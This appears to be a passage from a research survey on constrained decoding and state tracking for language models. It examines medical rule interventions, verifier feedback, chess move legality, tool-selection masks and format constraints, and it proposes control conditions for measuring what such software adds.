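The experiment used Meditron3-8B, a small medical model, on 1,000 generated cases of each kind. An answer counted as correct if it recommended steroids for a sensorineural case or did not recommend them for a conductive case.

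| Method | Sensorineural cases | Conductive cases |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to reason | 54.5% | 1.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 25.1% | 58.9% |
| Choosing among finished answers | 39.5% | Not reported |
| "Avoid" rules only | 40.3% | Not reported |
| "Replace" and "after" rules only | 33.7% | Not reported |
| All of these rules together | 83.5% | 77.9% |

Without instructions to reason, the model recommended steroids for nearly every conductive case. Reasoning made it more cautious in both conductive and sensorineural cases, and only the full system did better in both. The result for conductive cases is important because rules that simply pushed the model towards steroids would have made it worse. However, any answer that doesn't mention steroids passes a conductive case, even a vague referral to a specialist. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia found that some of the system's failures on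 sensorineural cases were vague referrals like this.

Although none of the rules inserts the recommendation itself, they contain the medical knowledge needed to interpret the two tests, and one adds that sudden sensorineural loss requires urgent treatment. The system intervened an average of 17.1 times per sensorineural case, so the 83.5 percent hardly measures Meditron's own ability to diagnose hearing loss.

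The software also keeps no separate record of the patient. Its rules match combinations of words, such as "Weber" followed by the opposite ear and "conductive", so it is closer to a filter for known mistakes than to a state tracker. The researchers wrote the rules after studying the model's usual errors and froze them before the final test. All the cases came from a few templates, so the result doesn't show how well the rules would work on real patients' notes.

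### How models respond to changed reasoning

A correction is useful only if it influences what the model writes next. Bhat and colleagues tested this by replaying saved maze traces up to each verifier message and making the model answer immediately, with and without the message. The first message in a trace raised the average probability of the right option from 0.40 to 0.88. Across all messages, the average increase was 33 percentage points on mazes and 8 on SpatialMap.

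The model clearly used the inserted text. But the 0.40 isn't its chance of success without help, because it had no opportunity to keep reasoning and find the mistake itself. The experiment also included no false or empty messages, so we can't tell how carefully the model evaluated the messages it read. It might have given up a right answer after a false correction.

Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia saw the opposite problem when they reviewed failures by hand. Changing the model's words did not remove the tendency that had produced them. Their rules forbid any diagnosis before the model has discussed the test results, but in one case the model opened by calling sudden sensorineural hearing loss the most likely diagnosis. The software deleted this, and the model wrote nearly the same sentence again. It took three rewrites to get a neutral opening. In another example, the model accepted a neutral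 opening and then misread the tuning fork tests almost at once.

In informal trials, another medical model, Aloe, named the urgent condition for almost every patient, so the rules had to redirect it repeatedly. The scores for its final decisions improved, sometimes several-fold, but they didn't reflect the quality of the surrounding text, which could become repetitive or contradict itself.

### Who wrote the reasoning

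A program detected the error in the maze trace and inserted the first-person sentence "Wait, I made an error at Step 2", which someone reading the finished trace may take as evidence that the model noticed its own mistake. On the Lean tasks, interwhen starts the model's next thought with "Now I am confident in my answer" once the code has compiled, although the model never expressed that confidence. A researcher who counted such phrases to measure how often a model reflects on its work would be counting messages the software inserted.

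The problem is worse when the software deletes the mistake, because the finished text then contains no sign of it. The text also mixes sentences that were the model's first choice, sentences it chose after a rule rejected its first choice, and sentences prepared by the person who wrote the rules. The software uses the model's probabilities to choose between the prepared sentences, so even those fit the surrounding style.

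The model writes the text that follows a correction, but that text depends on the correction. If the model in the maze retraces the path correctly, this shows that it can use a precise error message, but not that it could have found the error itself.

Labelling the inserted messages is the easiest remedy. interwhen already puts some messages in brackets with the heading "VERIFIER FEEDBACK", mostly after the reasoning has ended, and could do the same for its first-person messages. The model might respond differently to labelled messages, so this change would need testing. A separate log would not affect the model's responses. For the maze example, it could attribute each passage to its author as follows.

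| Passage | Author | Evidence about the model |
|---|---|---|
| The first corner, labelled as a right turn | Model | It made the error |
| Text written during the check and then discarded | Model | Whether it had begun to correct itself |
| "Wait, I made an error at Step 2" | Program | None |
| The retraced path | Model, after reading the message | It could use the correction |

A system is most likely to lose the discarded text in the second row. This text is the only direct record of what the model would have done without the message, and logging it would help estimate the recovery rate $r$. For an edited trace, the log also needs the deleted passage, the replacement, the rule that caused the edit and the probability the model had given to the replacement. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia publish logs of their runs, including statistics on each rule, and their paper shows several passages before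 and after editing.

A complete log can show which words the model generated, but not what determined its answer. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia cite several studies in which models' unedited explanations did not match what had determined their answers. In their own review, they also found that the model sometimes mentioned the tuning fork results only after it had reached a diagnosis.

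## Chess with and without a list of legal moves

Chess is well suited to comparing the same model with and without a program's help. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed the game as a test because it is simple and deterministic, and its exact state is always known. A short program can replay the moves to get the current position and list every legal move, and an engine such as Stockfish can grade the move a model picks.

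### Four abilities in one score

A model that predicts chess moves has to track the board, follow the rules and learn strategy, as *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) points out. A language model that plays a game must also write its move in a form the software can read, so its win rate depends on all four abilities.

A model can have some of these abilities without the others. Suppose a white knight on e4 is the only piece between the white king on e1 and a black rook on e8. A model that knows where every piece stands and how knights move may still move the knight, which is illegal because it exposes the king to the rook. Another model might avoid that mistake but choose a legal move that loses its queen. A third might find an excellent move but write it as "knight takes the pawn" when the software accepts only the starting square followed by the destination,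 `c3d5`.

| Help | What it supplies | What the model must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Board description | The position | Work out the legal moves, choose one, write it correctly |
| List of legal moves | Legality, the notation and part of the position | Choose a move and copy it correctly |
| Retry after an illegal move | Another attempt, and the information that the last move was wrong | Everything, unless the error message adds more |
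| Mask | Legality and the notation | Choose a move |

The list reveals part of the position because each entry shows where a piece stands and where it can go. If `g1f3` is on the list, the piece on g1 must be a knight, since no other piece moves that way. When only one move gets the king out of check, the list contains only that move, so the model has no choice to make.

A model given a list of legal moves can still write an illegal one, which a mask prevents. But the list lets the model compare all its options before choosing, whereas a mask acts only while the model writes the move.

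### The same positions with and without help

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games and on several smaller tasks. One task asked for a single move in each of 1,000 positions from those games. The model received either a description of the board or only the earlier moves, presented as a conversation from which it had to work out the position. Each version was given with or without the list of legal moves.

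Each cell in the table gives the percentage of legal moves, followed by the percentage that were among Stockfish's three best. The first four models reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | Board and list | Board only | Earlier moves and list | Earlier moves only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6 / 58.7 | 98.0 / 62.0 | 98.4 / 46.9 | 86.9 / 43.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 / 37.6 | 85.5 / 40.5 | 98.7 / 30.4 | 68.7 / 21.5 |
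| Doubao Seed 1.6 Thinking | 99.8 / 39.1 | 90.7 / 36.0 | 97.8 / 32.1 | 43.6 / 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 / 32.7 | 82.5 / 23.7 | 94.7 / 22.7 | 44.6 / 10.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5 / 25.9 | 71.6 / 29.3 | 96.8 / 20.1 | 72.7 / 20.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6 / 26.1 | 68.4 / 18.2 | 98.2 / 23.9 | 77.3 / 18.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.8 / 24.9 | 64.2 / 17.0 | 96.1 / 19.9 | 75.3 / 17.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.2 / 13.4 | 9.8 / 2.1 | Not reported | Not reported |
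| Random choice from the list | 100.0 / 14.8 | | | |

The random player is the most useful baseline for the other results. It made no illegal moves and picked one of the three best moves 14.8 percent of the time, without using any knowledge of chess. With the list, Qwen3 8B's moves were legal 96.2 percent of the time but no better than the random player's. Without the list, its moves were legal 9.8 percent of the time, so almost all its apparent knowledge of the rules came from the list.

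o3, in contrast, hardly needed the list when it had the board. It did worse when it had to work out the board from the earlier moves, and its choice of moves suffered even with the list. For Doubao, either kind of help made up for much of the other. It chose a top move in 36.0 percent of positions with the board alone and 32.1 percent with the list alone, but only 12.9 percent with neither.

Liu and colleagues read some of the answers that Doubao and DeepSeek-R1 gave without a board and found the models trying to reconstruct it in writing, which became very difficult in long games. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B mostly seemed to continue from the last move without reconstructing anything. Even so, GPT-4.1 made legal moves about as often as it did with the board, and Qwen3 235B made them more often. Game records are common in writing about chess, so these two models may have been continuing familiar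 sequences, though the experiment did not test this.

The researchers also trained Qwen3 8B on chess reasoning and then with rewards for legal and strong moves. When it was given only the board, its rate of legal moves rose from 9.8 to 87.6 percent. The trained model chose a top move in 20.2 percent of positions without the list of legal moves and 40.2 percent with it, so it still depended heavily on the list.

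### Whether the list makes models think less

Liu and colleagues also report a possible drawback of providing the list. Models such as Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3 often skipped the analysis and wrote a move immediately when they had the list, and they sometimes found better moves without it.

The paper supports this with a few examples and prints one in full. With the list, Qwen3 235B answered `e4e5` without any reasoning. Without it, the model compared five moves and chose `f1c4`. The paper calls `f1c4` better but gives no engine score for either move. The longer analysis also contains mistakes. It treats material as equal, but Black is a pawn ahead. It also marks down the natural move, retaking that pawn with the knight, because Black's queen could then take the knight. That reply is illegal because Black's own pawn on d6 blocks the queen.

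The paper does not compare how much the models wrote with and without the list, but the results for the 1,000 positions allow a partial check of whether the list led to worse moves. For Qwen3 235B, the list raised the share of top moves from 17.0 to 24.9 percent. Among its legal moves alone, the share barely changed, from about 26 to 28 percent. On average, then, there is no sign that the list made this model choose worse moves.

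When they had the board, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 chose slightly more top moves without the list than with it. The differences are 29 to 34 positions out of 1,000, and each could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 showed a similar difference, 28.7 against 25.0 percent, in a mode that forbade any written reasoning, so skipped analysis can't explain that case.

Without the list of legal moves, 41 percent of GPT-4.1's legal moves were top moves, compared with 27 percent with it. Comparing only legal moves probably favors the condition without the list, because the positions where the model made a legal move unaided were probably easier than the rest. A fair comparison would use only positions where the model made a legal move in both conditions.

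### Why whole games hide illegal moves

In full games, ChessArena allowed a model five retries after a failed attempt, and the model lost if it still had no legal move. When GPT-4.1 played without the list, 28.2 percent of its attempts failed: 9.8 percent were unreadable and 18.4 percent were illegal. If each attempt failed independently at that rate, a model with one attempt per move would get through 40 moves in about two of every million games. With five retries, it would do so in about 98 percent of games. Real failures aren't independent, since a model that misreads a position may misread it again, but retries still make a large difference.

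GPT-4.1 was rated 1623 without the list and 1686 with it, and the 95 percent intervals overlap. More than a quarter of its attempts without the list failed, which would be hard to guess from the ratings alone. DeepSeek-V3 was rated 1482 without the list, although 40.8 percent of its attempts were illegal. The random player, which always had the list, was rated 1524.

Among language models, o3 had the highest rating, 1948, even though format errors made 51.1 percent of its attempts unreadable to the software. Only 1.6 percent were readable but illegal. In these games o3 had the board but no list of legal moves. With the same help in the test with single positions, only 2 percent of its answers failed for any reason, so the failures in games are weak evidence about its chess ability.

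Of the 1,218 games, 31.1 percent ended because a model failed to produce a legal move, and 25.2 percent ended in checkmate. Most of the random player's wins came from such failures. No language model beat Maia-1100, an engine designed to play like a human amateur and rated 2220 here.

### Models that have to ask for the list

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) let a model choose at each turn whether to request the board, request the list of legal moves or make a move. The model had up to ten exchanges per turn and three attempts at each exchange. The models played Black in 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. A score of 50 percent means equal numbers of wins and losses, which is about what a second random player would get.

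Only reasoning models scored above 50 percent. Among the 44 models in the main comparison, reasoning models won 45.4 percent of their games on average and non-reasoning models won 0.7 percent. Of the non-reasoning models' games, 71.9 percent ended because the model failed to give a valid action, even though it could request the legal moves, and 2.8 percent ended in a loss by checkmate. Most of the rest were draws.

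The researchers then changed the help they gave two reasoning models, both set to low reasoning effort. FEN is a standard way to describe a chess position in one line of text.

| Help available | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Board picture and list on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board picture on request, list always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Board picture and list always in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
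| FEN board and list on request | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| FEN board on request, no list | 36.7% | 86.7% |

In the second row, the models received only information that they could have requested in the first. But o4-mini scored 20 points higher, so part of its difficulty was with the procedure for requesting information.

The last row is best compared with the fourth, which also describes the board in FEN but includes the list of legal moves. The paper's appendix makes this comparison, and both models did worse without the list. The loss for o4-mini is equivalent to only two and a half games out of 30 and could be chance. Grok's score fell by the equivalent of eight games, to below the random player's expected 50 percent. The main text instead compares the last row with the first and concludes that o4-mini improved without the list, so some models may be better off relying on their own reasoning.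 However, the board description also differs between those two rows. The first row uses a picture of the board, which leaves out information such as whether castling is still allowed, so the researchers had to switch to FEN when they removed the list.

The version without the list still gave the model some help. After an illegal move, the model received an error message that included the current board in FEN, so it had the position again when it retried.

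Kolasani and colleagues also matched the better models against a chess engine and estimated their Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength. With the list available, o3 on low reasoning effort reached about 758. The random player was rated about −122, and an average chess.com user 611.

### Judging a board by the moves it allows

The experiments with whole games can't distinguish errors in tracking the board from errors in applying the rules. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) tested board tracking alone in *Tracking World States with Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o the opening moves of real games and asked it to write the resulting position in FEN.

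The obvious way to grade the answer is to count the squares that match. But a board with a missing king matches the true one on 63 of 64 squares, or 98 percent, and is useless for playing chess. The researchers instead compared what players could do on the two boards. Let $S$ be the true position and $\tilde S$ the model's version. A program starts from $\tilde S$ and plays $m$ random moves that are legal there. The score is

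$$p_m(S,\tilde S) = \Pr\big(\text{the same } m \text{ moves are also legal from } S\big)$$

A second score swaps the two boards, which reveals moves that should be possible but are missing from the model's version.

If a random move that is legal on one board has the same probability $p$ of being legal on the other at each step, then $p_m = p^m$. Small errors therefore add up. With $p = 0.9$, a sequence of four moves is legal on both boards 66 percent of the time.

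The researchers used 10,000 games in five groups, cut off at lengths from 5 to 50 moves, and scored four-move sequences. GPT-4o's average score fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest, or from 0.88 to 0.35 per move under the formula above. Random boards scored about 0.0008 against positions five moves into a game, so GPT-4o had clearly followed much of the play in short games. The paper states that the chance of a legal next move stays near one, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.015.

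A model with a low score may still have a usable record of the position but write the FEN badly, as Harang and colleagues note. The result also depends on the prompt, and GPT-4o is an old model that does not reason at length before answering. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trains models to predict the complete state after every move instead of prompting existing ones for the final position.

### Explanations from the wrong position

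In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) asked models for a move and an explanation in 200 endgame puzzles. GPT-4.1-mini's moves were legal 51.2 percent of the time and matched the solution 8.2 percent of the time. Kimi-K2's moves were also legal about half the time, while those from three Llama models were legal only 3.8 to 6.8 percent of the time. Format errors may account for part of the difference, because the software found a move in 98.0 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's answers but in only 47.8 percent of those from Llama 3.3 70B.

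A second experiment tested how much an explanation affects the choice among legal moves. Qwen2.5-32B read a position and assigned probabilities to only the legal moves. In some runs, it first read an explanation that GPT-4.1-mini had written for a different puzzle. The table shows how often the correct move was among the three most probable.

| Style of explanation | Position only | With an explanation from another puzzle |
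|---|---|---|
| Brief | 42% | 26% |
| Calculation | 40% | 22% |
| Teaching | 36% | 30% |

The first two drops are larger than chance would readily explain, although the test had only 50 puzzles. Extra text alone probably didn't cause them, since explanations of the right puzzle with all references to moves and squares removed left the figures at 36, 42 and 36 percent.

Plausible text about the wrong position made Qwen less likely to favour the right move. The maze experiment in interwhen didn't test misleading messages like this. A system that inserts feedback could have the same effect if its tracker misread the board, even if a mask kept every move legal. However, Qwen had to score the moves immediately, and a model with room to reason might notice that the text didn't fit the board.

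### Newer models

The legality rates above all come from models that newer ones have surpassed, so they are not estimates for the strongest models of late 2026. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) cites ratings from the site ChessBench for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: 1745 at the "XHigh" reasoning setting and 1531 at "High". These ratings don't measure how often Astra attempts an illegal move without help, and ratings from different sites and opponents are not directly comparable.

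Pricope tested Astra on a harder kind of state tracking, in which it saw a final position and had to work out how the game reached it. On the "High" setting, Astra gave the right final answer in 2 of 24 attempts without tools and 6 of 24 when it could run code. The selection of the 12 tasks favoured ones Astra had already failed, so these success rates are not typical.

One task asked for a game of exactly 45 single moves. Astra produced a legal game of 47 moves and wrote that 45 was impossible because a pawn on g6 blocked a bishop. In a valid solution, the bishop crosses g6 before the pawn gets there. Astra could run code in that attempt, so its legal game is not evidence that it follows the rules unaided.

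## Choosing a tool: measuring what a constraint adds

One of the chess comparisons removed the list of legal moves and changed the description of the board at the same time, so it could not show which change affected the score. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) separates two changes that usually happen together when software restricts a model's output. It restricts the output to a fixed list of answers rather than using a tracked state, but a test of a tracker could use the same design.

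The model receives a request, such as "I need a car park with available lots near Marina Bay Sands", and a list of ten tools, which are programs it could call. It has to name the right tool or answer "None". Each of the 200 requests appears twice, once with a list that includes a suitable tool and once with a list that doesn't. In the second case the model should answer "None", because an assistant that always calls a tool will eventually call an unsuitable one.

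Lee tested three small Qwen3 models in English and Korean and ran every request five times. The prompt stayed the same in all three conditions:

- **Free answer:** the model writes up to 256 tokens.
- **Stopped answer:** the software ends the answer after the first line.
- **Restricted answer:** the model again has one line, and a mask permits only the ten names and "None".

Write $F$, $S$ and $R$ for the accuracy in these conditions. Then

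$$R - F = (S - F) + (R - S)$$

The first difference on the right is the effect of stopping the answer early. The second is the effect of the list on an answer that the software would have stopped anyway. A mask determines where an answer ends as well as which words it may contain, so the usual experiment, which compares only $R$ with $F$, attributes both effects to the list.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

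| Model and language | No suitable tool: free | Stopped | Restricted | Suitable tool: free | Stopped | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 16.5 | 43.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 38.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 34.0 | 45.0 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 30.5 | 41.0 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 72.5 |
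| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 55.2 | 68.7 |

With the smallest model in Korean, stopping the answer lowered accuracy by 20.0 points on requests that called for "None", and the list raised it by 19.5. A test with two conditions would show only the net loss of 0.5 points, and a reader would reasonably conclude that the restriction had no effect.

The largest model shows the opposite risk. On English requests that had a suitable tool, its accuracy rose by 59.6 points from the free to the restricted answer, but 53.7 of those points came from stopping early and only 5.9 from the list itself. Its free answers often named several tools, which Lee's scoring rule counts as wrong. Under the earlier rule that Lee adapted, another language model would have judged which tool the answer selected.

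Restricting the models' answers made them better at choosing a tool in all six rows and worse at abstaining in five. On average, tool choice improved by 30.1 points and abstention worsened by 14.7. With the restriction, the two smaller models named a tool 17 to 24 points more often when none was suitable. Accuracy across all requests rose by 7.7 points on average, so reporting only that figure would hide the decline in abstention.

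### What the list repaired and what it broke

Lee also looked at the individual answers behind these percentages. Compared with stopped answers, the list turned 698 wrong answers into correct abstentions. In 545 of these cases, the stopped answer had contained no readable choice at all, neither a tool nor "None". In the other 153 the model had made a readable choice, and it was wrong. None of the 698 was a right decision that the scoring rule had rejected because of its wording. Lee concludes that the list mostly repaired unreadable output and did not improve the models' judgement. (The count treats each of the five runs separately, so one request can appear in it several times.)

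The published accuracies imply that the list also turned 1,176 correct abstentions into wrong answers, even though "None" was always on the list. The software always took the most probable token, so the mask could not change an answer that was already on the list. The models must therefore have written nearly all of the lost abstentions in a form that the list forbids, such as "The right answer is None", which Lee's scoring rule accepts. The mask forbids the first word of that sentence, so the model has to begin one of the eleven permitted answers immediately, and the most probable beginning may be that of a tool instead of "None".

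Lee measured the probability the models gave to forbidden first tokens, which is one minus the feasible mass. The harm the list did to a request hardly varied with this masked probability below about 0.48, but rose steeply above it. The 0.48 threshold is uncertain, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.52, and Lee added this analysis after seeing the main results. The smallest model also fits the pattern poorly, because its masked probability was usually well above the threshold but did not reliably predict which correct abstentions the list would break.

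A threshold like this could still be useful to someone running a tracker. If the model would have written something forbidden about half the time or more without the mask, the answer it gave under the mask is worth checking.

The 698 repairs came from a setup that produces far more unreadable answers than an ordinary chat product would. Lee gave the models plain text to continue, although their developers intended them for chat. In the chat format, the smallest model's share of unreadable answers fell from 48.5 to 1.8 percent in English and from 65.2 to 1.5 percent in Korean. The masked probability was even higher in chat, because the models tended to start by repeating part of the prompt. Lee compared the formats only on answers without the list, so we don't know how the restriction would perform in chat.

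The second result comes from a larger group of 16 models, in which the list helped most where the stopped answers had been least accurate. Whether those answers had been unreadable or merely wrong made no clear difference. This comparison between models supports Lee's explanation less well than the count of individual repairs does.

Lee had also predicted, before collecting the data, that the list would break more of the correct abstentions in Korean than in English, but in two of the three models it broke more of the English ones.

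### Whether constraints harm reasoning

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether restricting a model's output makes it reason worse. That year, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models did worse when they had to reason inside a format such as JSON, a common notation for structured data. Many later papers attributed the decline to the mask, which blocks tokens that would break the format. The software company dottxt objected that the comparison was unfair. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) review the dispute in *Constrained Decoding: Harmful or Beneficial?* and mostly agree with the objection.

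A system usually asks for a format in the prompt and then enforces it with a mask, which makes the two effects hard to separate. *The Format Tax* (2026) measured each one. According to Lee, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6, which made enforcement look nearly harmless. But *The Format Tax* warns against applying this result to tool use, where a constraint determines which answers exist and not just how the model writes them. Lee's experiment starts from that warning, and its largest loss on abstention, 29.5 points, supports it.

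Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint. In their main example, the model must join the last letters of four names, so "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca" gives "oyaa".

- A *format constraint* requires the answer to appear in a certain notation but lets it be any text.
- A *validity constraint* also excludes answers that cannot be right. Here it requires exactly four letters.
- A *reasoning constraint* restricts the working. For instance, the system can force the model to begin with "Let's think step by step".

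In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". Suppose that after "oya" it assigned a probability of 0.6 to ending the answer and 0.4 to adding another "a". The validity constraint forbids ending there, so the probability of the second "a" rises to 1.

Masking divides the probability of a permitted output by the feasible mass at each step, as in the example of the robot and the milk. Feasible mass is never greater than 1, so with the same prompt and reasoning, a mask that permits the right answer can't make that answer less likely.

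The proof is sound but relies on two conditions. The model's reasoning must be the same with and without the mask, so the proof doesn't cover a mask that acts while the model is still reasoning. The mask must also permit every answer that the scoring rule would accept. Lee's experiment breaks the second condition because the list excludes "The right answer is None", which the scoring rule accepts. A list containing the right answer could therefore lower accuracy without contradicting the proof.

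Nguyen and colleagues deliberately broke the condition in an experiment. They asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then used a mask that forbade both words and permitted ten others, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. A mask that permitted only the two requested words had almost no effect.

The next table shows some of their results on the last-letter task, as percentages of correct answers. In one arrangement, the model reasoned in ordinary text and wrote only its answer in JSON. In the other, it had to put its reasoning in the JSON too. The prompt stayed the same within each arrangement.

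| Model | Free reasoning: no mask | Format | Format and validity | Reasoning in JSON: no mask | Format | Format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 | 0 | 35.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 | 90.4 | 92.7 | 93.3 |

When these four models reasoned freely, the format constraint made almost no difference because they already wrote their answers in a readable form. The validity constraint helped all four, and it helped the weaker ones most.

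The format constraint greatly raised the scores of two of the models when they reasoned in JSON, but most of that gain is repair, as in Lee's experiment. The evaluation rejected any output that didn't exactly match the required format, including valid JSON inside code fences. One of the published rejected outputs, from an eight-name version of the task, contains the right answer. A more lenient parser would have raised the score without any mask, so part of the gain depends on how strict the evaluation was.

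With both constraints on, Llama scored 71.0 percent after free reasoning and 2.0 percent when it reasoned in JSON. Nguyen and colleagues attribute gaps like this to the requested format, not the mask. They are probably right for models such as Qwen3.5 27B, whose JSON answers were usually correct even without a mask. The evidence is weaker for Llama because its unmasked JSON answers all counted as wrong, so the experiment can't show how well it reasoned without the mask.

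Forcing the models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped on mathematics problems, but it lowered one model's accuracy by 6.6 points on a set of competition problems. No proof like the one above applies to constraints on reasoning, which may remove good lines of thought along with bad ones. Nobody knows in advance which ones the model needs.

A tracker that permits only legal moves or existing names enforces validity constraints, so the proof gives some reason to expect it to help. The proof also shows that the help comes from information a person wrote into the decoder's rules, such as the fact that the answer had four letters.

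### Counting interventions

A score doesn't show how much of the output the constraint changed. Ma, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints*. They had Qwen3.5 9B write descriptions of car software components in a required, deeply nested structure. The experiment used 20 tasks with three runs each, under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained the full definition of the structure, but nothing enforced it. In the second, the prompt was the same and a mask enforced the structure. The third kept both the prompt and the mask, and the software also recorded every step at which the mask excluded the model's most probable token.

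| Condition | Outputs with the right structure | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Structure shown | 45 of 60 | Not reported here |
| Structure shown and enforced | 60 of 60 | 10.4 seconds |
| Structure shown, enforced and recorded | 60 of 60 | 13.3 seconds |

The mask excluded the model's first choice at 516 of 54,942 steps (0.94 percent). The outputs were identical with and without the recording, so it did not affect the experiment.

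Although the mask's intervention rate was below 1 percent, a quarter of the outputs had the wrong structure without it. The same five tasks failed in all three runs, and no others did. In those tasks the model wrote a list as a different kind of structure or nested an element in the wrong place, and a single token can cause either error.

The rate can also make a model look worse than it is. The mask intervened between 7 and 10 times in every output, including those for the 15 tasks that the model completed correctly without it. Many of the tokens it excluded in those 15 tasks must have been harmless. A log should therefore record which tokens the mask excluded, how often it intervened, and the results for each task. The mask also intervened at exactly the same steps in all three runs of each task, so the experiment is closer to 20 independent cases than to 60.

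Another way to count is to let the model write unconstrained and check the result afterwards. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, does this with a real state tracker. A small model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, translates English sentences into a formal notation for their meaning. For "Tom shook everybody's hands", the notation for "shake" includes `Patient +2`, which means the thing shaken is the second concept after "shake". The tracker must store this open reference until that concept appears, and the output can't end before then.

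Zhang replayed the finished outputs through the tracker up to the first token it rejected. The table covers 1,132 test sentences and models trained on different numbers of examples.

| Training examples | Invalid outputs | First error invisible to an ordinary grammar | Typical position of the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 271 | 145 | 71% of the way through |
| 1,256 | 152 | 88 | 80% |
| 9,057 | 50 | 32 | 89% |

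With more training, the model made fewer errors of every kind, but a larger share of the remaining ones depended on the state. They also came later in the output.

This replay can predict exactly which outputs a mask would change, provided the software always picks the most probable token. Zhang proves that the masked and unmasked outputs are identical up to the first rejected token, so the mask makes no difference if the tracker rejects nothing. In a check on 3,396 other outputs, all 2,960 that the tracker accepted were the same with the mask on. Of the 436 in which it rejected a token, 429 matched up to the first rejection, and the other seven differed one token earlier because two tokens had nearly equal scores.

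The replay takes little compute because it needs no further calls to the model. But it can't count interventions after the first, since the masked text diverges from the unmasked text at that point.

An evaluation can also separately judge the outputs that were valid only because of the constraint, as with the programs that compiled only because of a type checker. In Zhang's results, these rescued outputs were clearly worse than the rest. Zhang scored each output from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct meaning, and an invalid output scored zero. With 600 training examples, masking raised the average from 61.2 to 75.2. All of that gain came from the 271 outputs that had been invalid, so these must have averaged about 59 after masking, while the outputs that needed no help averaged about 80. With 9,057 examples, the rescued outputs averaged about 68 and the others about 93.

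Averages across inputs can mislead too. With 600 training examples, a randomly sampled output was invalid 55 percent of the time. If each attempt failed independently at that rate, eight attempts would all fail for about 0.8 percent of sentences. They all failed for 10.2 percent, because the model repeatedly made errors on the same long sentences. Estimates of how many redraws a system needs are therefore too low if they assume that attempts fail independently.

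Zhang's most striking demonstration tested the robustness of a method that always keeps in reserve a valid ending within the length limit. The method follows the model's preferred token only if the tracker can propose a new valid ending after it. Otherwise, it may have to write the next token of the reserve ending. For the test, Zhang withheld a share of the tracker's new proposals.

| Proposals withheld | Valid outputs | Tokens that were not the model's first choice | Average score |
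|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.6% | 91.3 |
| 25% | 100% | 25% | 56.4 |
| 50% | 100% | 44% | 43.9 |
| 75% | 100% | 60% | 37.2 |

Every output in every row was valid, but the quality of the content fell sharply. If only validity were reported, the four systems would look equally good. The third column shows that the software was producing much of the text in place of the model.

### Control conditions for a tracked system

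Lee's design adds a third condition to the usual two, which is enough to separate the effect of a stopping rule from that of a list. A state tracker can do more at once, since it may give the model information, block mistakes, interrupt the text and allow further attempts. Each of these could raise the score, and the table lists six conditions that would separate their effects.

| Condition | What it isolates | Where researchers have run it |
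|---|---|---|
| Bare model, with the same task prompt, stopping rule and number of attempts | What the model does alone | Lee's stopped answers match the prompt and the stopping rule |
| Tracker that only records | How often and where the model breaks the rules | Zhang's replay of finished outputs |
| State shown but not enforced | The value of the information | Chess with the board or the legal moves in the prompt; Ma and colleagues, with a fixed structure |
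| State enforced | The effect of blocking mistakes | Zhang's masked outputs; Ma and colleagues, with a fixed structure |
| Sham feedback | The effect of an interruption and another attempt | Proposed for tracked systems; self-repair of railway models comes close |
| Tracker with random proposals | What the tracker achieves without the model's choices | Random chess moves from the legal list; random values in the solver experiment |

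None of these studies ran all six conditions on the same tasks, so the complete set is also a proposal.

The second condition should produce exactly the same text as the first. If it doesn't, the recording software is interfering with the model and the counts are unreliable.

The third and fourth conditions are easy to confuse. Comparing the bare model with a system that both shows the model the state and enforces it measures the two effects together. A fuller test would also enforce the state without showing it, as Zhang did, because the two effects may overlap. In chess, for example, the effects of the board and the list of legal moves overlapped for Doubao.

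Sham feedback, the control that needs the most care, is a message about as long as a real correction but with no information about the state, such as "Please check your last step again". Without this control, a gain from feedback may only show that the model benefits from a second try.

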